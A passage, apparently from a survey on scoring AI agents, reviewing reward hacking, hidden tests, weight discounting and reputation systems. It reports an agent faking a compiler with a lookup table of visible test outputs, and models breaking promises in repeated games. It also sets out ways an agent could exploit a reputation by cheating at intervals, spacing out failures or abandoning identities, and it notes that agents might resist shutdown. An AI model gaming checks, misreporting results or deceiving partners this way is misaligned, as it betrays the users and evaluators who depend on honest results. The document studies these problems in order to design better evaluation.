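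They trained models for clinical counselling and for creative writing, and measured the quality of each with a separate benchmark. The table shows results averaged over the last quarter of training.

| | Reward alone | With evolving penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward-model score | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Counselling, benchmark | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Writing, reward-model score | 12.19 | 10.93 |
| Writing, benchmark | 56.0 | 60.8 |

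The penalties lowered the reward-model scores but raised the benchmark results above the best that training on the reward alone ever reached (3.69 and 58.9). Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

This is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal to keep revising an incomplete score. The results also show that an additive penalty discourages a habit without ruling it out. The most common habits in counselling persisted at low rates until the end of training, when replies still showed an average of almost two of the 20 penalised habits, compared with more than four without penalties. The method also relies on the proposing model to detect a habit, so an error that both the proposing model and the reward model miss would remain.

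### A profile or a single number

If evaluators publish a profile, which reports each dimension separately, they don't have to decide how much a gain on one dimension should offset a loss on another. AgentAudit publishes a profile along with its composite score, and also classifies how the agent behaved. "Unsafe compliance" means that the agent understood a malicious instruction and carried it out. "Safe by incompetence" means that it did no harm only because it failed to understand the task.

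Two of the tested models, Sarvam 105B and Llama 3.3 70B, had composite scores of 57.6 and 45.7. Sarvam complied unsafely on four of the nine tasks and was safe by incompetence on two, while Llama complied unsafely on two and was safe by incompetence on five. The composite scores don't show that Sarvam mainly needs better protection against attacks, while Llama mainly needs to become more capable. Which model scores higher also depends on the task. Llama averaged 65 and Sarvam 27 on the banking, email and jailbreak tasks, but Sarvam averaged 73 and Llama 36 on the other six.

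A profile can also help readers notice faulty measurements. AgentAudit classified Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour on the email task as unsafe compliance and GPT-5's as safe by incompetence, yet their composite scores were 91 and 30 respectively. The more worrying behaviour scored much higher, so either the score or the classification is probably wrong. A reader who saw only the scores would have no reason to suspect this. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged all the runs, including its own.

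Profiles have weaknesses too. A developer can advertise whichever dimension looks best. Readers still have to weigh the dimensions themselves, and may do so less carefully than the designers of a published formula would. A profile settles a comparison only if one agent is at least as good as the other on every dimension, and this becomes rarer as dimensions are added. If a coin toss decided which of two agents did better on each dimension, one agent would win every dimension in half of comparisons with two dimensions, but in only 1 in 512 comparisons with ten. Scores on real dimensions usually rise and fall together to some extent, so clear winners are more common than that.

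A buyer can work with a profile, but training methods such as GRPO need a single number to determine which answers to reinforce. A developer who trains an agent on a profile therefore has to choose a rule for combining the scores, and the agent will adapt to that rule even if nobody outside the company sees it.

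## Discounting, hiding and randomising the weights

Agents adapt to the weights in a score, whichever aggregation rule the evaluator uses. An evaluator who expects this can give less weight to measures that are easy to inflate. The evaluator can also hide the weights or tests, or draw them at random, so that agents don't know in advance what will count.

### Committing to a smaller weight

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a scorer who estimates each agent's quality from one measure that agents can inflate. Agents differ in quality and also in gaming ability, meaning how cheaply they can inflate the measure or how much they want to. In the simplest version,

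measure = quality + weight × gaming ability

score = weight × measure.

Suppose quality and gaming ability are independent, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The score then differs from quality by (weight − 1) × quality + weight² × gaming ability, so the average squared error is

(1 − weight)² + weight⁴.

The first term is the cost of giving real quality too little credit, and the second is the cost of gaming.

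| Weight | Reason for choosing it | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignore the measure | 1 |
| 1 | Accurate if nobody games | 1 |
| 0.68 | Accurate given the gaming it provokes | 0.318 |
| 0.59 | Best weight to commit to | 0.289 |

A scorer who collects data before anyone has a reason to game the measure will give it a weight of 1. Once agents respond by gaming it, the score is no better than one that ignores the measure. Refitting the weight to the new data lowers it to 0.5. Agents then game less, so the next refit raises it to 0.8. The swings shrink until the weight settles at about 0.68.

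A weight slightly below 0.68 is even better. Because 0.68 makes the best use of the data, a slightly lower weight uses the data almost as well. It also reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative. The weight that best balances these two effects is 0.59.

The scorer has to stick to this weight, which is hard because a weight of 0.74 would fit the resulting data better. Switching to 0.74 after the agents have acted would cut the error to 0.258. But if agents expected that weight, they would game more, and the error would be 0.370. An evaluator who refits a score to fresh data every few months therefore loses the benefit of the discount. Frankel and Kartik add that competing users of the data can't easily discount it either, since each would lose out by using it less than fully.

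The discount itself lowers the error by only 9%, from 0.318 to 0.289. Most of the improvement over a weight of 1 comes from allowing for gaming at all. If gaming is twice as easy, the last two weights in the table fall to 0.50 and 0.42, with errors of 0.50 and 0.46. As long as quality and gaming ability are independent, the best committed weight never falls below about 79% of the weight that refitting would reach. The gain can be much larger if the best agents game least, and in some such cases the best weight is above 1.

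In this model, gaming does damage only when agents differ in their ability to game. If every agent inflated the measure by the same amount, the scorer could subtract it. The model also assumes that gaming shrinks in proportion to the weight, which is plausible for padding answers or courting users but not for tricks that either work or don't. Suppose memorising the answers to a test raises the measure by 50 points and takes effort equivalent to 5 points of score. Memorising is worthwhile at any weight above 0.1, so lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 doesn't discourage it.

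### Discounting one measure among several

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the problem to several measures. A scorer combines them into one published score, and a user who sees only that score decides how much to rely on the agent. In general, a measure should get less weight if it is less accurate or if agents differ more in their ability to game it.

Suppose the measures are test results and user ratings, which are equally accurate when nobody games them. Suppose also that agents differ twice as much in their ability to inflate ratings as in their ability to inflate test results. The parameters from Ball's example then give the following weights and errors.

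| Arrangement | Weight on tests | Weight on ratings | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer ignores gaming | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.395 |
| User sees both measures | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.377 |
| User sees only the best combined score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.376 |
| User can commit to a decision rule | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.375 |

The best combined score gives ratings too little weight to discourage gaming, and gives tests too much so that the score stays right on average. A user who could see both measures would prefer weights of 0.335 and 0.289 on the same data. Because the combined score doesn't reveal its components, the user can't switch to those weights, and agents have no reason to expect a switch.

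This is an argument against publishing a profile of separate dimensions, since buyers could use it to undo the discount. But hiding the components has little benefit here, lowering the error only from 0.377 to 0.376. Even if nobody could game the tests and agents differed five times as much in their ability to inflate ratings as in the table, hiding the components would lower the error by only about 1.4%. A profile that helps buyers notice a faulty measure or a dangerous weakness is probably worth more than that reduction in error.

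Discounting has worked in a field experiment with people. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2018), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, built a phone app in Kenya that paid participants if an algorithm guessed from their phone use that they had, for example, a high income. They first paid people to change particular habits, to see how easily they could do it. Text messages were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing communications easier than incoming ones. The researchers then compared a standard prediction rule with one that allowed for these differences. Telling participants how the rule worked reduced the standard rule's performance by 17% on average and the adjusted rule's by 6%.

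An evaluator of AI agents could run a similar test by rewarding one dimension at a time and checking how much that dimension's score rises without the work improving. This would show which measures to discount.

### Drawing the weights at random

In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service should not know which parts of a subject their examination would cover, so that they would study all of it. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) tests this reasoning in a model with two tasks. The employer wants balanced effort, but each worker finds one task easier and only the worker knows which. If both tasks earn the same known rate, the worker puts all effort into the easier one. Offering a choice of pay schemes can't get both kinds of worker to do both tasks either, as long as each scheme is a known weighted sum of performance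 on the two tasks.

Now suppose a coin toss, after the work is done, decides which task earns 1 per unit of effort, while the other earns nothing. Effort on one task costs the worker 10% more than effort on the other. A risk-averse worker will hedge by doing some of both. If r measures risk aversion, the gap between the two efforts is ln(1.1)/r when r is above about 0.2.

| Aversion to risk, r | Effort on the cheaper task | Effort on the dearer task |
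|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Getting workers to hedge raises the employer's wage bill, because a worker who dislikes risk demands higher pay for bearing it. Ederer and colleagues prove that known weights are better for the employer if the worker isn't averse enough to risk, if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, or if balance between the tasks isn't valuable enough.

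A model trained to maximise expected reward corresponds to the first row. The coin toss gives each task an expected rate of one half, so the model learns the same behaviour as it would with a fixed weight of one half on each. Ball reaches a similar conclusion about scoring, that if agents care only about the expected outcome, random weights with the same average leave gaming unchanged and make the score less accurate. The argument for random weights may hold better for developers, because a company that would lose most of its customers if its agent dropped down a ranking has good reason to avoid risk.

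In training, a developer can get balanced effort more directly by using a known but curved reward formula. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a pay formula of this kind could always match a random one at lower cost, but they set such formulas aside because people find them hard to understand. That objection matters much less for a training reward. In the example with the 10% difference in cost, rewarding the sum of the square roots of the two efforts would lead a risk-neutral agent to put 21% more effort into the cheaper task than into the other, instead of putting all its effort into the cheaper one.

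Random selection also helps when measuring every dimension would cost too much. In the earlier example with three equally valued dimensions, a score that always counted the same two could reduce the value of the work by up to 18%. If the evaluator instead picks two of the three at random after each piece of work, all three have the same expected weight. Even a risk-neutral agent then divides its effort evenly, and the evaluator still pays for only two measurements. This works only if the agent can't predict which two will be picked, and it makes each score noisier.

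In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, using a cheap judge model to score the answers against a checklist. At each training step, the method left a random 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the reward. All answers to the same question were scored on the same criteria, so their scores stayed comparable. A stronger judge then graded the models on separate benchmarks, using the full checklists. The table shows the results for a model with 8 billion parameters, averaged over the last 200 of 600 training steps.

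| Stronger judge's score | All criteria | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria during training slowed the gaming but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak when training used all the criteria, and 16.4 points when it dropped half of them. Peak scores were similar either way, so a developer who could tell when to stop training would gain less from dropping criteria.

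These gains don't contradict the result for risk-neutral agents. Yang and colleagues show that, before rewards are normalised within a group, dropout changes only the scale of the average training signal. They suggest that the benefit comes from noise, which is greatest for answers that owe their advantage to a single criterion, but they present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. Normalisation may also contribute. If two rewards have very different spreads, normalising after drawing one of them gives both equal influence on average, whereas normalising their sum lets the one with the larger spread dominate.

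Leaving out criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria reward the same habit and each independently has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested dropping similar criteria as a group, which raises that chance to 50%. This improved the stronger judge's scores further.

### Hidden tests

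Evaluators of coding agents hide the tests more often than the weights. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see and repeatedly run tests of individual features. Hidden tests then checked combinations of the same features, all of which the written specification required. The gap is the difference between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests.

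Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, averaged a gap of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the experimenters organised its repeated attempts. Stronger models generally had smaller gaps. The worst gap grew with program size, from 21 points among tasks whose reference solution was under 10,000 lines to 100 points among those above 25,000 lines.

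In one run, the agent was asked to write a compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and wrote a program that looked them up. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected by visible score, so it chose the lookup table.

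Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping function couldn't find columns that its joining function had added.

A positive gap can arise without gaming, although Zhao and colleagues treat any such gap as a sign of it. Suppose an agent gets each feature right 95% of the time, independently. It will pass 95% of single-feature tests but only 86% of tests that combine three features, a gap of 9 points without any gaming. *Countdown-Code* also warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones doesn't by itself prove reward hacking. The gap does show how far the visible score overstates the program's usefulness.

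*EvilGenie* (2025) avoids the difference in difficulty by holding out a random 30% of each problem's original tests, up to a maximum of ten, without telling the agent. A gap between the scores on the visible and held-out tests is then better evidence that the agent fitted its program to the tests it saw. But with ten held-out tests, each one changes the score by 10 percentage points. According to Zhao and colleagues, using language models to judge the code detected reward hacking in this benchmark better than the held-out tests did.

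Showing agents more of the tests is not a reliable alternative. When Zhao and colleagues added combination tests to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but grew by 25 on the compiler task, and it hardly changed on several others. More visible tests seem to help an agent that can build the combinations but has had no incentive to, and may not help one that lacks the ability.

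### The price of secrecy

Hiding tests also deprives agents of useful feedback. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents handled a series of requests on the same software. Leaving the tests from earlier requests in the code raised the results of two models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, by 4 to 5 percentage points. The gain was about the same whether agents or people had written the existing code. Some of it came from warnings when a change broke something that had worked, and the rest came from seeing names and conventions that later hidden tests relied on. An agent without the earlier tests may therefore lose points for a sound program that uses different names. A specification should state any convention that the hidden tests depend on.

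Published scores can also reveal hidden weights and answers. If an evaluator publishes scores on five dimensions and their weighted sum, anyone with the results of five sufficiently different agents can solve for the five hidden weights. On a hidden test with 100 yes-or-no questions, a developer who changes one answer at a time and watches the exact score can recover every correct answer in about 100 submissions. Even without recovering the answers, a developer can submit many variants and keep the luckiest result. Limiting submissions and publishing rounded scores slow this down.

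A model can learn a checklist during training without reading it, because the reward reinforces whatever satisfies the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which fixed checklists became outdated as the model changed.

Fixing an agent with hidden tests gradually uses the tests up. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes a method that builds agents from specifications and hides 30% to 60% of the tests. When an agent in production fails a hidden test, the method makes that test visible and rebuilds the agent. This is a sensible way to repair faults, but it leaves hidden only the tests the agent already passed. Unless someone adds new ones, the hidden pass rate will tend to overstate the agent's quality. For benchmarking, the method generates new tests for each trial.

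Secrecy may even make a score less accurate. Ball points out that secrecy helps if it reduces every agent's return from gaming equally, but can hurt if agents form different beliefs about the rule. Developers who can afford many probes would learn more about a hidden score than small developers would, which would widen the differences in gaming ability that make scores less accurate in these models.

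A developer whose agent ranks low under a secret rule also can't tell whether the agent is poor or the rule is faulty, and outsiders can't check whether the evaluator favours anyone. These objections are stronger against hidden weights than against hidden test questions, because an evaluator can keep the questions secret while publishing the specification, dimensions and weights in advance, and can release old questions as it replaces them. Björkegren and colleagues estimated that disclosing the decision rule in their setting would reduce performance by less than 8% once the rule allowed for people's responses, a modest loss in return for letting people see how they were judged.

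## Scoring agents over long periods

A test, hidden or not, covers only the work an agent does while taking it. An evaluator can also keep scoring the agent for months on its work for customers. A longer record reduces the effect of luck. If an agent's true success rate is 70%, its measured rate has a standard error of about 14 percentage points over 10 tasks and 1.4 over 1,000. Scoring over months also reveals faults that no test catches on the day, such as code that breaks when somebody changes it. If customers consult the record, the agent also has a reason to avoid bad work, because it can lose jobs later.

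Scoring agents for longer doesn't solve every problem. A forecaster who knows nothing can still pass a calibration test in the long run, and observing agents is less informative if they behave differently when observed.

### Reputation in a simulated labour market

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built AI-Work, a simulated gig platform on which language models compete for paid jobs. In each round an agent either bids for jobs or gives up the income and trains one of its skills. The platform keeps a separate public reputation for each agent on each kind of task. Every result y, from 0 to 1, updates two running totals, r for success and s for failure:

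r ← λr + y

s ← λs + (1 − y)

reputation = (r + Wa) / (r + s + W).

Here λ is the forgetting factor. The base rate a is the average of all agents' recent results on that kind of task, and the prior strength W determines how much the base rate counts. A newcomer has no results, so its reputation equals a. In the basic market, λ is 0.85 and W is 1.

The platform ranks bids by reputation^0.6 × (price/budget)^−0.4, with a little random noise. An agent with a reputation of 0.90 can therefore charge 84% more than one with a reputation of 0.60 and rank equally.

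Eight models, mostly from 2025, competed for 100 rounds against two fixed rules. The table shows four of the models and one of the rules, which is to always bid 80% of the budget on the best-paid jobs.

| Agent | Market share | Rounds spent training | Average reputation, out of 5 | Average winning bid, share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 2.9% | 3.34 | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 1.9% | 2.80 | 74% |
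| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 13.0% | 3.36 | 73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 0% | 2.68 | 86% |
| Fixed rule | 5.2% | 11.1% | 3.33 | 80% |

Of these models, Gemini invested the most and had the best reputation, but excluding Llama, the two that trained least won more work than Gemini. Three agents with nearly the same reputation had market shares ranging from 5% to 15%, so price and the choice of jobs evidently mattered a great deal.

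The platform's rules changed how much agents invested in training. When the platform published the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut one another and trained less. Paying agents in proportion to quality instead of a flat fee increased training on average and raised clients' measured benefit from 0.31 to 0.66 across several versions of the market. The effect on training was less reliable than the effect on clients, and it varied with how long the platform kept results and how noisy its records were.

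Agents also trained more often when it cost them little. When budgets fell to $1 during simulated recessions, GPT-5 agents with a simple prompt trained in 14% of rounds, up from 2%. Agents prompted to assess themselves, their rivals and their long-term plans trained in 25% of rounds, up from 9%.

However, AI-Work says little about cheating. An agent's results depend on its hidden skill, so it can neglect its skills but can't accept a job and deliberately do it badly.

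### How much to remember

The forgetting factor, λ, sets how long good and bad conduct count. With λ = 0.85, a prior strength of 1 and a base rate of 0.5, an agent with a long perfect record has a success total that settles at 1/(1 − 0.85) = 6.67, so its reputation is 7.17/7.67, or 0.93. Three failures in a row cut that to 0.60. Under AI-Work's ranking rule, the agent would then have to halve its price to stay as attractive as before. Fourteen successes in a row bring its reputation back above 0.90.

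With λ = 0.99, the perfect record scores 0.995, and three failures lower the score only to 0.97. Even ten failures in a row leave it at 0.90.

| Forgetting factor | Perfect record | Failures in a row to fall below 0.60 | Successes to get back above 0.90 | Typical fluctuation at a steady 70% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.93 | 3 | 14 | 11 points |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 10 | 32 | 7 points |
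| 0.99 | 0.995 | 51 | 143 | 3 points |

A reputation with a short memory falls soon after an agent's work declines, but it also recovers soon after the work improves, and bad luck can lower it as much as bad work. A long memory is fairer to an honest agent that has a bad week, but it also lets a dishonest agent exploit its good reputation for a long time before customers notice. No single value of λ avoids both problems, though an evaluator could publish two reputations, one with a short memory to catch sudden changes and one with a long memory to measure the agent's usual standard.

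### Attacks on a long record

The formula ignores what a task is worth. Suppose an agent completes 200 jobs worth $1 each, which at λ = 0.99 gives it a reputation of 0.994. It then accepts a $10,000 job, takes the money and delivers nothing. Its reputation falls to 0.983, the same as if it had failed a $1 job.

A buyer that relies on the score alone has no protection against this. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorising payments between AI agents, points out that a global reputation score doesn't limit the value at risk. Weighting results by their stakes would make the $10,000 failure count for more, but only after the buyer had lost the money. A cap on the value of the next job, based on the value of the jobs the agent has already done well, limits the loss in advance. Tomašev and colleagues propose such caps for agents with little trust. They also note that an agent with a high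 overall reputation may still not meet the requirements of a particular high-stakes task.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, treat reputation as capital that an agent can keep earning from or use up by cheating. Their model separates the level of a reputation from its maturity, meaning the amount of evidence behind it. Both attract business. A better and longer record therefore gives the agent more to lose by cheating, but customers also entrust it with more that it could steal.

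Suppose an agent earns a profit of $10 a round by working honestly and values each round's income at 99% of the previous round's, so its business is worth $1,000 to it. If it cheats, it has to work under a new name for 50 rounds without profit before customers trust it again, which costs it about $400. It gains by cheating if it can steal more than that. If regaining trust takes only 10 rounds, the amount it must steal to gain drops to about $96. A $200 deposit that it forfeits for cheating would raise either amount by $200. Gatta and colleagues warn that deposits also make honest work more expensive.

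An agent can cheat at intervals instead. If buyers require a reputation of 0.80, a skilled agent that otherwise always succeeds can cheat on one task in six at λ = 0.99 and never fall below 0.80. At λ = 0.85, older results count for less, and the agent can cheat only once in 22 tasks. But an honest agent that succeeds 90% of the time would then fall below 0.80 after about nine in ten of its failures.

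Averaging can also reduce the penalty for a failure. AI-Work averages an agent's results on jobs of the same kind completed in the same round. An agent with a perfect record loses 4 points of reputation if it fails one of three such jobs, compared with 13 if it fails a job on its own.

*Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) notes that cycles of exploiting and restoring a reputation can occur only if the player cares enough about the future, because restoring a reputation means first giving up short-term gains to do good work. An impatient agent would cheat and not try to restore its reputation.

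Starting again under a new identity may be easier than recovering. In the memory example, at λ = 0.85, an agent that has fallen to 0.60 needs 14 successes to get back above 0.90, while a newcomer starting at 0.5 needs 6. At λ = 0.99, the agent needs 143 and the newcomer needs 5. A longer memory, meant to hold agents to account, therefore makes it far more attractive to abandon an identity with a bad record.

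Friedman and Resnick studied this problem on the early internet in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). Cooperation can survive when new identities are easy to get, if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have earned a good name. They proved that no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than this one in a large population whose members play for a limited time, meet at random and occasionally make mistakes. Raising the prior strength in the reputation formula has a similar effect. With W = 20 instead of 1, a newcomer at λ = 0.99 needs 161 successes to pass 0.90. Honest newcomers need them too, and this is the social cost in the paper's title.

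Friedman and Resnick considered two alternatives, an entry fee and permanent pseudonyms. An entry fee lets customers trust newcomers at once but shuts out some who would earn too little to recover it. Permanent pseudonyms would remove the cause of the problem, and standard encryption can provide them without revealing the holder's identity.

Existing registries of AI agents require little track record before an agent can appear trustworthy. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for such registries on blockchains, lets anyone create an identity. *AgentValve* reports that one top rating is enough to lift the median rated agent past a trust threshold of 90 on each of three blockchains, even leaving aside the fake ratings described in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026).

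The agent behind a permanent name can also change. A developer could earn a reputation with an expensive model, then run a cheaper one under the same name. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) observes that classical reputation systems assume stable identities and don't deal with replaced code. An evaluator could log the version behind each result and start a partly new record whenever the version changes, but somebody has to verify the version.

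Finally, an agent has little reason to protect its reputation when its work is about to end. The agent earning $10 a round would lose at most $40 of later profit by cheating with four rounds left. AI-Work's designers reduced the incentive to cheat by telling agents that each round had a 1% chance of being the last, although every simulation ran for exactly 100 rounds. On a real platform, the client could hold back part of the payment until the agent has left and its work has proved sound.

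### When good conduct lasts

Reputation may fade even without a final round. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, study a long-lived player who deals with a succession of short-lived ones. The players in their leading example could be a seller and its customers:

| | Customer trusts the seller | Customer is wary |
|---|---|---|
| Seller gives good service | 2 for the seller, 3 for the customer | 0 and 2 |
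| Seller gives poor service | 3 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

In a single deal, the seller earns more from poor service whatever the customer does. Customers expect poor service and are wary, so the seller gets a payoff of only 1. Both would do better with good service and trust.

Now suppose customers think the seller might be a committed type who always gives good service. An ordinary seller can imitate that type. Fudenberg and Levine proved in 1992 that a sufficiently patient seller then earns almost 2 on average, counted from the start of the game.

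Cripps and colleagues show that the effect is temporary if customers see only imperfect signs of the seller's conduct. Their theorem requires that good service sometimes looks bad and bad service sometimes looks good, but that enough observations would still reveal any fixed way of behaving. If the committed conduct would not be an equilibrium in a single deal, customers almost surely learn eventually that the seller is an ordinary one, and play settles into an equilibrium of the game without a reputation.

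When monitoring is imperfect, one more bad sign hardly changes a well-established reputation. The seller is therefore tempted to lapse, and repeated lapses eventually expose the seller. Under perfect monitoring, a reputation can last forever because the first lapse would expose the seller at once.

The reputation formula has the same weakness when it never discounts old results. A failure after 1,000 successes lowers the score by only a tenth of a point when λ = 1, whereas when λ = 0.85 it lowers the score by 13 points, however long the record. Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need some process that keeps renewing customers' uncertainty, such as a chance that the seller's type changes. Frequent model updates may do this for AI agents, since customers can't be sure that each new version is as good as the last.

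The theorem covers what happens eventually, not how soon, so it doesn't rule out good conduct over a few thousand tasks. It also assumes that customers draw exactly the right conclusions from every sign. The practical lesson is that reputation works best as a supplement to checks and payments. If these already make good work worthwhile on each task, the agent isn't tempted to do bad work and doesn't need its reputation to restrain it.

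Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, asks how much future an agent needs before it will work hard. A client pays a bonus w for each verified success and can dismiss the agent after a verified failure. Verification detects the outcome with probability s. High effort raises the chance of success from p_L to p_H and the agent's cost from c_L to c_H. Su's theorem states that high effort is worthwhile if the agent's discount factor δ, the weight it gives to the next period relative to the present one, is at least

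δ* = max{0, [(c_H − c_L) − ws(p_H − p_L)] / (wsp_L − c_L)}.

Suppose the bonus is 10, and more effort raises the chance of success from 50% to 70% and the agent's cost from 1 to 2.5. If verification detects 80% of outcomes, the threshold is zero, because the bonus alone covers the added cost. The threshold rises to 0.33 if verification detects 50% of outcomes, and to 0.70 if it detects 40%. Su concludes that a long relationship can substitute for monitoring, and that a developer can raise δ by preserving an agent's identity, memory and account.

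The proof assumes that slacking always leads to dismissal and honest effort never does, but a hard-working agent sometimes fails and a lazy one sometimes succeeds. With 50% verification, the client dismisses the hard-working agent in 15% of periods and the lazy one in 25%. If dismissal still leaves the agent with nothing, these probabilities raise the threshold from 0.33 to about 0.95. No amount of patience is enough with 40% verification. A client can reduce the problem by judging the agent on many results at once, since luck matters less over a hundred tasks than over one.

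There is little evidence that persistence matters. In Su's simulation, removing it changed the return on computing costs by only 0.1%, which Su attributes to bonuses already large enough to make the threshold zero. In a separate experiment, Su told a language model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. The model succeeded on 86.7% of 60 tasks with this message and 90.0% without it, a difference well within chance. The threat was only verbal, and three of the four kinds of task were too easy to show an effect, so the experiment doesn't establish how models would respond to real consequences.

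A model that neither remembers its past jobs nor gets retrained on their results can't learn from a lost reputation. The developer may be a better target for such incentives, because it loses the customers and can learn from that. There is also a danger, which Su acknowledges, that a capable agent with its own stake in continuing to operate might learn to resist being shut down.

### Lying and trust in repeated games

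*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models keep their word when they meet the same partners repeatedly. Five agents played each game for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do and then acted. It then saw everyone's choices, rated the others' trustworthiness and received those ratings before writing its next plan.

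In groups of copies of one model, the effect of repetition on honesty varied by model and game. In the Diner's Dilemma, where agents split a restaurant bill and each gains by ordering an expensive meal, GPT-5.2 broke its announcements at least 90% of the time in every round. Claude Opus 4.6 broke all of its announcements in the first round, 6% in the second and 12% to 28% after that. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless somebody bears a cost, GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements rose from 10% to more than 30%.

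In the games with the most lying, agents that broke their announcements were usually following their private plans, not changing their minds. But breaking an announcement isn't always harmful. Llama 4 Maverick's agents announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, which left their group better off than GPT-5.2's group. A reputation score based only on kept promises would have been near zero for both models.

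When different models played together, some treated announcements as commitments and others as empty talk. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Ten rounds is short, but in that time the agents that lost out didn't close the gaps by learning which agents to distrust.

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured trust by how much agents paid to check a teammate. In a survival game, a team escapes if one member gives the correct four-part password. Checking a part costs a coin, an agent that gives a wrong password dies, and waiting is dangerous too. Three of the four players were copies of the tested model, and the fourth followed a script that controlled when it was wrong. Chen compared how many checks the model made with and without memory of earlier games.

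| Model | Checks per game without memory | With a reliable teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 |

Four models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85%, which saved money and time. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking and did worst whenever the teammate made errors, mainly because its teams took too long to act. But an agent that builds trust in order to abuse it would have an opening once its partners stopped checking.

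The timing of failures mattered more than their number. After a teammate failed twice in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at that teammate. When the same two failures were far apart, the share was 24%, about the same as for a teammate that had never failed. For Claude Opus 4.6, the difference was smaller, at 53% against 37%. An agent could therefore escape much of the scrutiny by spacing out its bad work. However, the teammate followed a script and did not choose when to fail, and each schedule of failures had only ten runs per model, so how well this strategy would work remains untested.

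### Outcomes that arrive late

Software offers the most direct evidence on delayed outcomes, because version history shows what happened to every line after a project accepted it. Even so, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) describes several studies of AI agents' code that reached conflicting conclusions. Popescu and colleagues found that lines written by people survived longer than lines from any of five agents. Xia and Miller found no significant difference in how soon agent and human code was changed or removed, but they found that agent code was corrected at a rate about 49% higher.

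Rahman and colleagues analysed 854,139 lines of code that agents and people had added to 215 projects. They ran the analysis in 88 ways, varying choices such as how to follow a line that moves and whether to compare code only within the same project. Code from agents working under human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code in almost every analysis.

The results for Devin, an autonomous agent, depended on the statistical method. When the researchers compared code across projects and treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code was changed sooner. But lines in the same project often change together, and after the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses found a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. Comparisons within projects found no difference. The finding that agent code needs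 more corrections also depended on how the analysis inferred the reason for a change. Simple keyword rules agreed with human judgements much less well than language models did.

These results give no general reason to think that accepted agent code survives for less time than human code. They don't show how well a test score predicts survival, because all the code had already passed whatever review its project required. The maintainability experiment described earlier showed that code can pass its tests and still make the next change harder, and in the American job-training programme, short-run results predicted long-run results poorly.

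Survival is only a proxy score. Developers change code to extend it as well as to repair it, and useless code may survive because nobody touches it. *Will It Survive?* (2026), an earlier analysis of the same 215 projects, found that a file's size and recent changes were better predictors of whether agent code would be modified than the code's own text. An agent scored on survival could therefore score well by putting its code in files that rarely change. Counting later defects and reversals would be a better proxy, provided the evaluator can identify them reliably.

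Waiting also makes a score less current. Rahman and colleagues followed the code for at least five months, and in that time a developer may have replaced the model that wrote it. An evaluator can publish a provisional score when the client accepts the work and revise it as later results arrive. Those results should count towards the version that did the work, so that a new model's score doesn't reflect an old model's faults or successes.

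## Checking that recorded results were earned

Every scoring rule described so far assumes that the recorded results are true, so it treats a false result the same as a true one. Tests, audits and logs can expose false results, but each misses some, so evaluators usually need several of these checks.

### How many false claims survive

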